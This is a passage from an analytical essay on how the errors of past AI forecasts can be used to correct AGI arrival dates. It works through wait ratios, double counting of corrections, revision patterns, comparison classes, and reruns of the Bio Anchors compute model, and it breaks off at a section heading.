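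This much widening would suit a forecaster whose 80% ranges had contained only about 61% of outcomes. Coverage was about as low for company revenue in the AI Digest survey, but that was a single outcome and the survey's worst result, so it doesn't show that AGI forecasts need this much widening.

Widening the interval multiplies the two-year figure by eight, but the increase comes entirely from the shape of the lognormal curve, which is unreliable in the early tail. For dates this close, the capabilities of current AI systems are better evidence than the spread of past errors.

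## When past errors apply to a new AGI forecast

Scaling, regression and intervals built from past errors all assume that old forecasts show how wrong a new one is likely to be. For scaling, the full argument is:

1. Past AI forecasts had a typical wait ratio (actual wait divided by predicted wait) of r.
2. The new AGI forecast comes from the same process as those forecasts.
3. Errors grow in proportion to the wait, so r is the same for a 20-year forecast as for a two-year one.
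4. AGI is similar to the events in the record.
5. A reader should therefore multiply the predicted AGI wait by r.

Selection and shared causes make r hard to estimate. But even if we knew r exactly, the correction could fail because the forecasters have changed, because long forecasts err differently from short ones, or because AGI is a different kind of event.

### Whether forecasters have already corrected themselves

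A forecaster who learns about an error may fix it before publishing the next forecast. A reader who then adjusts the new forecast for the same error corrects it twice.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes a similar difficulty with judging Open Philanthropy's forecasts by older ones. The foundation's staff know the results of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert political forecasts, and many have had calibration training. The experts in those studies couldn't have known the results and had probably had little or no such training, so their errors may be a poor guide to the staff's.

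Eli Lifland's AGI forecasts show how double counting could happen. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median was 2060 in 2021. In July 2022 he moved it to about 2050, noting that he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Suppose a reader looks at the same two benchmarks and decides to halve AGI waits:

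| Forecast in July 2022 | Wait in years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's old median | 38 | 2060 |
| Old median, halved by the reader | 19 | 2041 |
| Lifland's new median | 28 | 2050 |
| New median, halved by the reader | 14 | 2036 |

The reader wanted a correction to 2041 but gets 2036, because Lifland had already made part of it. The correction that remains is

r / s

where s is the forecaster's new wait divided by the old one, both counted from the day of the revision. Here s is 28/38, or 0.74, so the reader should multiply the new wait by 0.5/0.74 = 0.68, which gives 19 years again.

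This calculation assumes that the whole revision was a response to the benchmark errors. If half of it (on the logarithmic scale) had other causes, the remaining correction would be 0.58 and the date would be late 2038. Forecasters seldom explain their revisions in enough detail for readers to work out what share was a response to the errors.

Forecasters sometimes state that they have already used a correction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the grading of AI 2027 among the reasons for its new forecasts. If events kept moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in 2028, earlier than either Lifland or Kokotajlo had expected. Lengthening the new timelines because of that 65% would use the same grading twice.

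Forecasters don't always correct the errors they know about. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The AI record is mixed. Steinhardt's forecasts improved within a year of the MATH surprise, but Hypermind's stayed far too low on MMLU, and LEAP's panelists again expected too little progress in 2025. A reader therefore has to check the same forecasters' recent errors.

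### How AGI medians have moved

The surveys of AI researchers provide the longest series of AGI dates:

| Survey | Median date for high-level machine intelligence | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | about 27–37 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 37 |
| Late 2023 | 2047 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 17 |

The earliest row comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which they posted online long after running the survey. They used an easier definition, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, so their date isn't directly comparable with the others. The 2022 figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

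The researchers have made a large correction since 2022. Counted from December 2024, the 2022 median is about 35 years away and the 2024 median about 17, so s is roughly 0.5. A reader planning to halve the 2022 wait because of benchmark errors should first check how much of that correction the 2024 median already includes.

Individual forecasters have moved in both directions. This table shows the medians that the AI Futures Project has recorded for two of its members:

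| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| End of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

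The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group reconstructed some of the early dates. In 2018, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the group took this to mean a median of about 2070.

In 2025, Lifland moved his date later after the group corrected its timelines model and lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. In early 2026, he and Kokotajlo moved their dates about 18 months earlier, partly because they now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. They shortened their forecasts slightly again in August 2026 and made a larger change that November in response to METR's report on Anthropic.

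The Metaculus crowd's AGI forecasts also changed direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the crowd's predicted time to AGI had shortened from about 50 years to about five, but its predicted dates moved somewhat later between 2025 and 2026. A reader who had adjusted the 2025 forecasts by extending the earlier trend would have moved them the wrong way.

### What a run of revisions shows

Economists can test whether past revisions to a forecast help predict the next one, even before the event happens. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. That information includes the forecaster's earlier forecasts, so an efficient forecaster's past revisions shouldn't help predict new ones. If forecasters can tell that they will probably choose an earlier date next month, they already have reason to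 choose it today.

To apply the test, we fit

revision = c + d × previous revision + error

to successive forecasts of the same event. For an efficient forecast, c and d are both zero. If d is positive, forecasters tend to respond to news in several small steps, so a revision in one direction makes another in the same direction more likely. Nordhaus tested forecasts of economic growth, energy use and oil prices and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests.

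The rule concerns averages, so applying it to AGI medians takes some care. It holds exactly for the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed year, such as Kokotajlo's 30% for 2040, which he raised to 40% in early 2020. A median date, however, moves later as time passes without AGI, even if there is no other news. For example, if a forecast has a median wait of 20 years and σ = 0.8, its median date moves about four years later after ten such years. The chance of an early arrival balances this drift on average, but a series of forecasts that is still running excludes the cases where AGI arrived early.

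The researchers' median forecasts have moved earlier three times in a row since 2016. If each revision were equally likely to go in either direction, this would happen one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of inefficiency. The revision between 2016 and 2022 was also only about a year.

Counting how many revisions moved a forecast later or earlier can also mislead. Each year, an efficient forecaster might have a 90% chance of moving a date one year later and a 10% chance of moving it nine years earlier after a rare breakthrough. The average revision is zero, but there is a 35% chance that ten revisions in a row will be towards later dates.

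Lifland's record allows a rough test. His ten dates give nine revisions and eight pairs of successive revisions, with a correlation of about 0.7 within the pairs. This matches the pattern Nordhaus found, but eight pairs are very few, the dates are rounded, and the gaps between them range from two months to about a year and a half. The pattern also failed at the turning points. In November 2025, after two revisions towards later dates, it would have predicted a third, but Lifland barely changed his date in January and moved it 18 months earlier in April.

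Each AGI forecast has been revised only a few times, so it would help to combine the revisions of several forecasts. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) considers pooling revisions across events. The AI Impacts surveys would allow this, since researchers have repeatedly estimated when AI will be able to do many of the same tasks. But one new model can change dozens of those estimates at once, so the revisions may not be independent.

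This also weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the move towards earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. The methods are different, but the people using them saw the same AI systems and can read one another's forecasts. The shift is good evidence that forecasters learned something, and the new dates already reflect what they learned.

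Even if we could show that forecasters respond too slowly, the correction might be small. Suppose each revision is typically followed by another in the same direction that is d times as large. The revisions still to come add up to

last revision × d / (1 − d)

The researchers last moved their forecast five years earlier, from 2047 to 2042. With d = 0.3, they would eventually move it another two years earlier, and with d = 0.6, another seven or eight. These values of d are invented, but they show that slow revision alone doesn't justify halving a 17-year wait.

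### Errors in longer forecasts

Most of the resolved AI questions were settled in less than about six years, while many AGI forecasts extend decades ahead. Other technologies have longer records. Farmer and Lafond studied the costs of 53 of them, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. From each past date, they forecast later costs by extending the recent trend up to then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

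Their model assumes that the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. If the forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes, the average squared error τ years ahead is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks. The term τ comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which does more damage the further ahead the forecaster extends it. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about the size of the shocks.

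The table gives the square root of this formula, so the typical error is in multiples of a typical yearly shock:

| Years ahead | Error with 5 yearly changes | Error with 16 yearly changes | Second error divided by years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 0.36 |

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that good years for a technology tend to follow other good years.

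Dividing these errors by the rate of progress converts them into years. Solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year, and the typical yearly shock was about 15%, so an error of one shock equals a year and a half of progress. With 33 years of data, the simple formula gives an error of 3.7 years (74% of the wait) for a cost that the trend reaches in five years, and 8.8 years (44%) for one it reaches in 20. Good years tend to follow good years, and allowing for this would raise both errors by roughly a third.

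For a steady trend, errors become roughly proportional to the wait only when the wait is long, so a range of wait ratios from one-year questions could be too wide for a 20-year forecast. For AGI forecasts, errors may not shrink as much relative to the wait as it gets longer, because forecasters disagree about which trend to extend and what level of it would count as AGI.

The formula describes the size of errors, while scaling by r corrects their average direction. The evidence for a constant ratio is weaker here. Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test. Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, which may have hidden some cases where progress stalled. A ratio learned from the short forecasts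 in their data would be about 1 and would miss the small bias at long range.

Studies of predictions that gave dates suggest a similar ratio. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it. Shorter forecasts were more accurate than longer ones, and forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. But a comparison of predicted and actual waits leaves out events that never happened, so it may understate how often forecasters were too early.

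Muehlhauser doubts that we can learn much from such studies, because old forecasters rarely stated probabilities and many of their predictions are too vague to score. For example, a pocket calculator or a chess program might satisfy a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He also doubts the baselines that Fye and colleagues used to judge accuracy. He commissioned a follow-up on longer forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from too. The general technology record is therefore a reason not to assume a large bias in long-range forecasts, but it can't rule one out.

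### Which events resemble AGI

The choice of similar events matters even more than the horizon. Many forecasts about benchmarks and mathematics predicted dates that were too late, while predictions of human-level AI have tended to be too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Sixty-one years later they still can't, so his wait ratio is already above 3.

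In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made from the 1950s onwards. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI with human-like abilities, and the researchers assigned each a single median date. The most common predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. The researchers found no evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

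The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The error is in the comparison between experts and others, so the pattern of predictions that AI is 15 to 25 years away may still hold.

The choice between these records can reverse the correction. The table applies several ratios to an invented forecast with a 20-year wait:

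| Comparison class | Wait ratio | Corrected wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 2022 forecast of Olympiad gold | 0.4 | 8 |
| AI Digest's five benchmarks | 0.94 | 19 |
| Technology forecasts in general | about 1 | about 20 |
| Simon's forecast of human-level AI | above 3 | more than 60 |

Averaging the logarithms of 0.4 and 3 with equal weights gives a ratio of 1.1, which moves the forecast two years later. Giving the Olympiad 60% of the weight gives 0.9, which moves it two years earlier. A small change in how similar a reader thinks AGI is to each event is enough to reverse the direction of the correction.

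Expired AGI predictions are at least about the right event. But because AGI hasn't arrived, every prediction whose date has passed was too early. This is the reverse of the early-resolution problem, where only the early events have happened. A fair count must also include predictions with later dates. Even a complete list would cover only one event, just as all 95 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection depend on the same arrival date.

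AGI forecasts are still unresolved, but we can calculate how likely each one was to stay unresolved for this long. With σ = 0.7, Simon's 20-year forecast from 1965 had a 6% chance of being unresolved after 61 years if r is 1, and a 49% chance if r is 3. This is evidence of a high r for people like Simon at that time. The 2016 survey's 45-year forecast is almost no evidence about r, because its chance of being unresolved after ten years was 98% if r is 1 and 88% if r is 0.5.

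Forecasters in 1965 had no systems that could write software or pass university exams. The ratio of actual to predicted time may also have fallen since then, as Platt's law implies. For example, a 20-year prediction made in 2012 would have a ratio of 0.9 if AGI arrived in 2030.

Selection effects may also make published AGI dates too early. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. Lifland corrected for a similar bias in 2021, assuming that people drawn to AI safety tended to favour short timelines. He has since moved his median more than 25 years earlier. This shows how much a reasonable-sounding correction can depend on the comparison behind it, though it doesn't prove that his correction was wrong.

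Errors in past benchmark forecasts may help correct AGI forecasts because the benchmark forecasts are recent, concern the same technology and often come from the same people who forecast AGI. Faster progress on mathematics and coding may also bring AGI closer by speeding up AI research.

The main problem is that a system can do well on a benchmark while lacking many other abilities, but most definitions of AGI require nearly all of them. Suppose AGI needs ten abilities, and a forecaster expects each of them in 20 years. If nine arrive after 10 years and one after 30, the typical wait ratio for the abilities is 0.56, but the ratio for AGI is 1.5 because AGI has to wait for the slowest ability. This matters because benchmark records cover few of the abilities that seem slow to arrive, such as physical work and long projects without clear goals.

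A careful forecaster may already allow for this. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to do most of the 32 narrow tasks within ten years but put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away. They could still have been too pessimistic about the last few abilities, especially if AI that is good at research helps develop them.

General technology forecasts cover longer periods and many more separate events, but their accuracy varies widely by subject. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of them to be good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. A forecaster who treats AGI as an ordinary technology would therefore expect delays, but treating it as a computing advance suggests that a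 forecast like Kahn and Wiener's would be about right.

A better comparison class would contain recent, long-range forecasts of when AI could do entire jobs, including physical ones. Few such forecasts have resolved. The 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 tasks come closest because the organisers chose the tasks in advance and included robotics as well as language. The overall ratio for those forecasts was near 1 in 2023. Hinton's forecast about radiologists covered a whole profession, and its ratio is above 2. Neither result supports halving the forecast wait for AGI, but most of the 2016 tasks are much narrower than a job, and radiology is a single case.

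## How far each method moves an AGI date

The same correction can move one published AGI date by a decade and another by a few months. This section therefore applies each method to three recent forecasts, which come from different groups, define AGI differently and have medians from 2032 to 2050.

### The starting forecasts

In the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts announced in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2042, a wait of 17 years. The term means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents had all published at leading AI venues, but only about one in ten of the people invited replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

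To calculate the chance of arrival within ten years, we also need the spread of the forecast. In the previous round, in 2023, the 10% point was 2027 and the median was 2047, which implies a σ of about 1.5. That σ puts the 25% point at about 2032, in line with the figure 80,000 Hours gives for that round. We can use this σ for the 2024 survey if the researchers were about as uncertain a year later.

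The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

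Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the experts forecast a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A σ of 0.9 fits the earlier half of that distribution.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. Including that chance moves the median to about 2057.

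Metaculus uses a third definition. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a single software system that, among other things, has general robotic abilities and can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and participants can exchange text, images and audio. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because robotics lags behind other areas, and too lenient because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

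On 15 March 2026, the crowd's median date for AGI was September 2032, six and a half years away, according to a copy of the question (Anthony, 2020) saved by Longterm Wiki. We can take the spread from an October 2025 copy, which had a median of June 2033 and the middle half of the distribution between October 2028 and June 2045. A lognormal distribution of the wait with σ = 1.4 fits all three dates almost exactly.

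### Correcting the survey's date

Counted from December 2024, scaling the survey's 17-year wait gives these dates:

| Ratio | Where it comes from | Corrected wait | Corrected median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | Count of the 2016 survey's 32 tasks that AI had reached by 2023 | 15.8 years | 2041 |
| 0.65 | Midway between two forecasts of AI company revenue | 11.1 years | 2036 |
| 0.4 | Experts' 2022 forecast of Olympiad gold | 6.8 years | 2032 |

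The ratio of 0.93 is the least distorted by selection, because it covers a fixed list of tasks, including those AI couldn't yet do. It also comes from earlier respondents to the same survey series, although AI progress may have surprised researchers more since 2016.

The revenue ratio is harder to defend. The AI Digest respondents had a ratio of 0.6 on a question the organisers had fixed in advance. The superforecasters' ratio was at most 0.7, but Todd scored their forecast months before its deadline, which makes underestimates easier to find. Using the AI Digest survey's five benchmarks instead would give a ratio of 0.94 and move the date by only one year.

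The Olympiad ratio is the most distorted, since it comes from one widely reported surprise that was partly luck. Even unbiased forecasts can give a ratio this low if we count only events that have already happened.

The crude regression on the 2016 tasks gives a wait of seven years and a date of about 2032, almost the same as scaling by 0.4. This agreement doesn't make either result more credible, because the regression leaves out nine of the 32 tasks. Including them gives a date between 2035 and 2046, depending on the assumed σ.

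Widening the distribution leaves the median at 2042. In the earlier example, σ rose by 50%, from 0.8 to 1.2. The same percentage increase here raises σ from 1.5 to 2.25.

### Ten-year chances

AGI hasn't arrived in the two years since the survey, so the chance of arrival in the next ten must exclude dates that have already passed. If F(t) is the probability of arrival within t years of the survey, the chance is

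(F(12) − F(2)) / (1 − F(2))

For r = 0.65, F(12) is 0.52 and F(2) is 0.13, so the ten-year chance is 0.39/0.87, or 45%. The table shows the same calculation for each forecast, counting ten years from late 2026. The LEAP medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, but the ten-year chances include the 20% probability that it doesn't. The regression changes only the median, not σ.

| Correction | AI Impacts survey | LEAP experts | Metaculus |
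|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2042, 36% | 2050, 15% | September 2032, 62% |
| Wait × 0.93 | 2041, 37% | 2049, 16% | April 2032, 64% |
| Wait × 0.65 | 2036, 45% | 2042, 27% | June 2030, 72% |
| Wait × 0.4 | 2032, 56% | 2036, 43% | October 2028, 81% |
| Crude regression | 2032, 55% | 2034, 52% | February 2032, 64% |
| σ × 1.5 | 2042, 32% | 2050, 22% | September 2032, 53% |

The ratio makes a large difference. For the LEAP experts, the ten-year chance nearly triples between no correction and r = 0.4. But the starting forecast matters even more, since the uncorrected chances range from 15% to 62%. Part of that range comes from different definitions, because Metaculus could declare a system general while most LEAP panelists still saw jobs it couldn't do.

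The forecasts' medians start 18 years apart, but the regression brings them within two years of one another. Its line is nearly flat, so it predicts almost the same wait whatever the forecaster said. The corrected dates therefore depend almost entirely on the timing of the 2016 tasks, not on the AGI forecasts.

Widening raises the LEAP experts' ten-year chance, because their median is far beyond 2036, and lowers the Metaculus chance, because that median is well before 2036. For the survey, widening would slightly raise the chance of arrival by 2036 if we counted from December 2024. But the wider distribution also puts 17% on the two years that have already passed, and excluding those years brings the ten-year chance down to 32%.

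Removing past dates also changes the medians. The survey's uncorrected median moves from 2042 to 2045, and the median for r = 0.4 moves from 2032 to 2035. The widened median moves the most, to about 2053. Widening doesn't change the median at the time of the forecast, but it puts more probability on early dates, and the median moves later as those dates pass without AGI.

These probabilities also depend on the borrowed spread. If the survey's σ were 0.7 instead of 1.5, scaling by 0.4 would raise the chance of AGI within ten years from 31% to 78%, rather than from 36% to 56%. When a forecast is very uncertain, moving its median changes the chance of AGI by a given date less.

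### Why distant dates move further

Scaling moves a date earlier by

(1 − r) × predicted wait

so a longer wait means a larger shift. With r = 0.65, the shifts are:

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | 2 years | 8 months |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | 6.5 years | 2 years 3 months |
| AI Impacts: high-level machine intelligence | 17 years | 6 years |
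| LEAP experts: AGI | 24 years | 8 years 5 months |
| AI Impacts: all occupations automatable | 73 years | 26 years |

The first row refers to a separate Metaculus question with an easier standard. That question's median was 23 June 2028 as of June 2026. The last row uses the December 2024 survey's median of 2098 for automating all occupations.

Scaling therefore has little effect on people who already expect AGI soon, even if it applies equally to them. Much of the shift for distant forecasts comes from assuming that errors grow in proportion to the wait. If the error were a constant eight months, the 2098 date would move by eight months instead of 26 years. The resolved AI questions are too short-range to test which assumption is more accurate.

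Scaling also shrinks the gaps between forecasts. The survey's two questions describe similar events but have medians 56 years apart. Multiplying both waits by 0.4 reduces the gap to about 22 years, but it doesn't make the researchers' answers more consistent or either date easier to interpret.

### Matching the correction to the forecaster

A ratio describes the errors of the people whose forecasts produced it. AI 2027's pace multiplier had a February 2026 value of 65%. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace means a wait ratio of 1/0.65, or 1.54, which makes dates later. The 65% is easy to mistake for a wait ratio because it looks like the revenue ratio of 0.65.

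By August, progress was at 70–90% of the predicted pace, which gives wait ratios between 1.1 and 1.4. Applying these ratios to the AI Impacts survey would move its median from 2042 to between 2044 and 2049. Correcting for the forecasting panels' errors instead would move it earlier.

Events could fall behind AI 2027 and still move faster than most researchers expected, because the scenario was deliberately faster than its authors' median forecast. Even AI 2027 was too slow on revenue. Todd notes that it put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

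A ratio based on one group's past errors can mislead when applied to another group's forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, company leaders expect AGI in two to five years. Multiplying by the Olympiad experts' ratio of 0.4 would shorten this to between ten months and two years, treating the most optimistic group as if it had been too pessimistic. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders implies a ratio between 1 and 3, which gives two to 15 years.

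The LEAP experts have a short forecasting record. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. In the survey that produced the 2050 date, the panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, almost nine-tenths of the growth the experts expected by December had already happened. This suggests the experts were still expecting too little progress in spring 2026, although the evidence comes from only one model and one benchmark.

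But the panel's earlier errors may be partly out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. Experts raised their average answer from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale of technological importance that runs to 10. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Superforecasters' AGI dates also seem to have moved earlier. In 2022, 33 of them gave AGI, as Metaculus defines it, only a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. The median superforecaster on LEAP now gives a date of 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The definitions differ, so we can't measure the change exactly, but adjusting the 2026 date for the full 2022 error would probably correct part of that error twice.

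### Correcting the inputs instead

Scaling, regression and widening adjust a forecast without examining how the forecaster produced it. If the forecast comes from an explicit model, a reader can instead find the input that was wrong, replace it and run the model again.

The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020, which estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, explains how it worked:

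1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain.
2. Estimate how fast the computation available for training will grow, from trends in spending and chip prices.
3. Add algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computation. The combined total is called effective compute.
4. Find the year in which the available effective compute reaches the amount AGI needs.

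If growth is steady, the last step is

wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold each year. In 2025 John Crox compared her inputs, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI data for 2020–25 and found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year.

Most of the error came from algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson assumed algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%, a threefold improvement. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson estimated spending and chip prices fairly accurately but left out the trend towards longer training runs.

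Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She chose a slower rate, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined problem than on a general one.

Later research suggested the opposite. Matching AlexNet had become easy, with few improvements left to find, while frontier progress was much faster. The source's 68% would have been far too low even without her downward adjustment.

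Suppose training AGI takes a trillion times more effective compute than is available, the order of magnitude that Astral Codex Ten mentions. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait is 21.6 years, and if it grows 10.7-fold a year, the wait is 11.7 years. The second wait is 0.54 times the first whatever the size of the compute gap, which in this case is a reason to expect errors to grow in proportion to the wait.

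Astral Codex Ten also reports that the median moved from 2053 to 2043, but this change didn't come from correcting the inputs. It concerns Davidson's 2023 model, an updated version of Cotra's that allowed AI to speed up its own development. Davidson still used a rate of algorithmic progress that was much too low. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the estimate moved again, to 2030. (Cotra's personal forecast was a separate matter, and by 2022 she had shortened it to 2040.)

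Multiplying Davidson's 20-year wait by 0.54 would have shortened it to about 11 years, for a date of 2034. The rerun gives an earlier date, probably because faster growth also makes AI start speeding up research sooner, an effect that a single ratio can't include.

Correcting inputs shows which assumption failed and whether the failure is likely to matter again. A wrong growth rate affects every year of the forecast, while a wrong starting value might shift the date only once. The method also doesn't require a set of resolved forecasts, since Crox could check yearly growth rates long before anyone could check the AGI date.

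But Crox could replace only the inputs that had data. Nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, so that estimate remains as uncertain as it was in 2020. This uncertainty matters less when growth is faster. If AGI needs ten times more computation than assumed, it arrives 1.8 years later at 3.6-fold annual growth, but one year later at 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten adds that dropping all but the most plausible of Cotra's comparisons barely changes the result.

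The rerun also assumes that growth will continue at close to the recent rate, which is itself a forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised the original model for using single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time. As a result, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Replacing one fixed growth rate with another corrects the median but could leave the new distribution just as overconfident.

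Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a different model with newer inputs, gives a later date than Crox's rerun. It resembles Cotra's model but estimates the computation AGI needs from the measured relationship between training compute and performance. With its default inputs, its median for transformative AI is 2036 and it gives a 70% chance by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. Those inputs extend historical trends and don't represent the considered view of Epoch AI's staff.

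New inputs can also make a date later. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project revised the model behind AI 2027 and moved its date for the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before then. Scaling the group's previous dates by 0.65 would have made them earlier.

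## How much the shift depends on a few resolved questions

The most complete set of resolved AI forecasts, the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey, gives a wait ratio r of 0.93. This ratio moves the December 2024 survey's median for high-level machine intelligence from 2042 to 2041. Changing the verdicts on a few of those tasks, or selecting different tasks, would move it by several more years.

### Disputed verdicts

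Levermore counted 10 tasks that AI had reached, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The table uses other counts in the earlier formula, again with σ = 0.6, and applies each resulting ratio to the survey's 17-year wait.

| Tasks reached | r | Corrected wait in years | Corrected median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.16 | 19.7 | 2045 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 18.3 | 2043 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 15.8 | 2041 |
| 13 | 0.77 | 13.0 | 2038 |
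| 15 | 0.68 | 11.5 | 2036 |

Changing one verdict changes r by about 7%, which moves the date by roughly a year. Levermore's range covers about eight years, and even the direction of the shift is uncertain, since a count of 7 or 8 makes the date later.

Some disputes are about how well an AI must perform to count as a success. The StarCraft task required AI to beat the best human players. *Forecasting AI Progress* notes that DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server but didn't beat the very best. Levermore first counted this as a success, then as a failure. He made the opposite change for the task of explaining moves in a game. According to another copy of his analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, the two changes worsened the researchers' Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The count of successes stayed at 10, so r didn't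 change.

The high-school history essay had to earn high marks. Levermore couldn't find an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned them, and when a reader asked a history teacher to mark one, the teacher gave it 5 out of 9. Levermore later said GPT-4 probably met the standard, but he left his count unchanged.

Whether the Atari task has been achieved depends on the word "all". In March 2020 DeepMind announced that its Agent57 system had beaten a human baseline on 57 games, but there are hundreds of Atari games. *Atari early* (Grace 2020) argued that the task was probably feasible anyway, because researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list. Levermore didn't count it. The forecast is also uncertain, since only about 20 people answered each version of the question. Grace gives their median as 2026, while Zhang and colleagues combined the answers differently and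 got late 2033. If we accept the success, the task's wait ratio is 0.4 using Grace's median or 0.2 using Zhang's.

Levermore may also have counted too many tasks. For the Python task, the system was supposed to get only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. A language model trained on public code has probably seen many sorting programs, so it may not meet that condition.

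A grader who accepted StarCraft, Atari and the essay would count 13 tasks and get a date of 2038. A grader who rejected the Python task and the explanation of game moves would count 8 and get 2043. Both sets of verdicts are defensible. The survey series doesn't show which is right, because Grace and colleagues asked about all 32 tasks again in 2023, whether or not they thought AI could already do them.

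### Tasks with a shared cause

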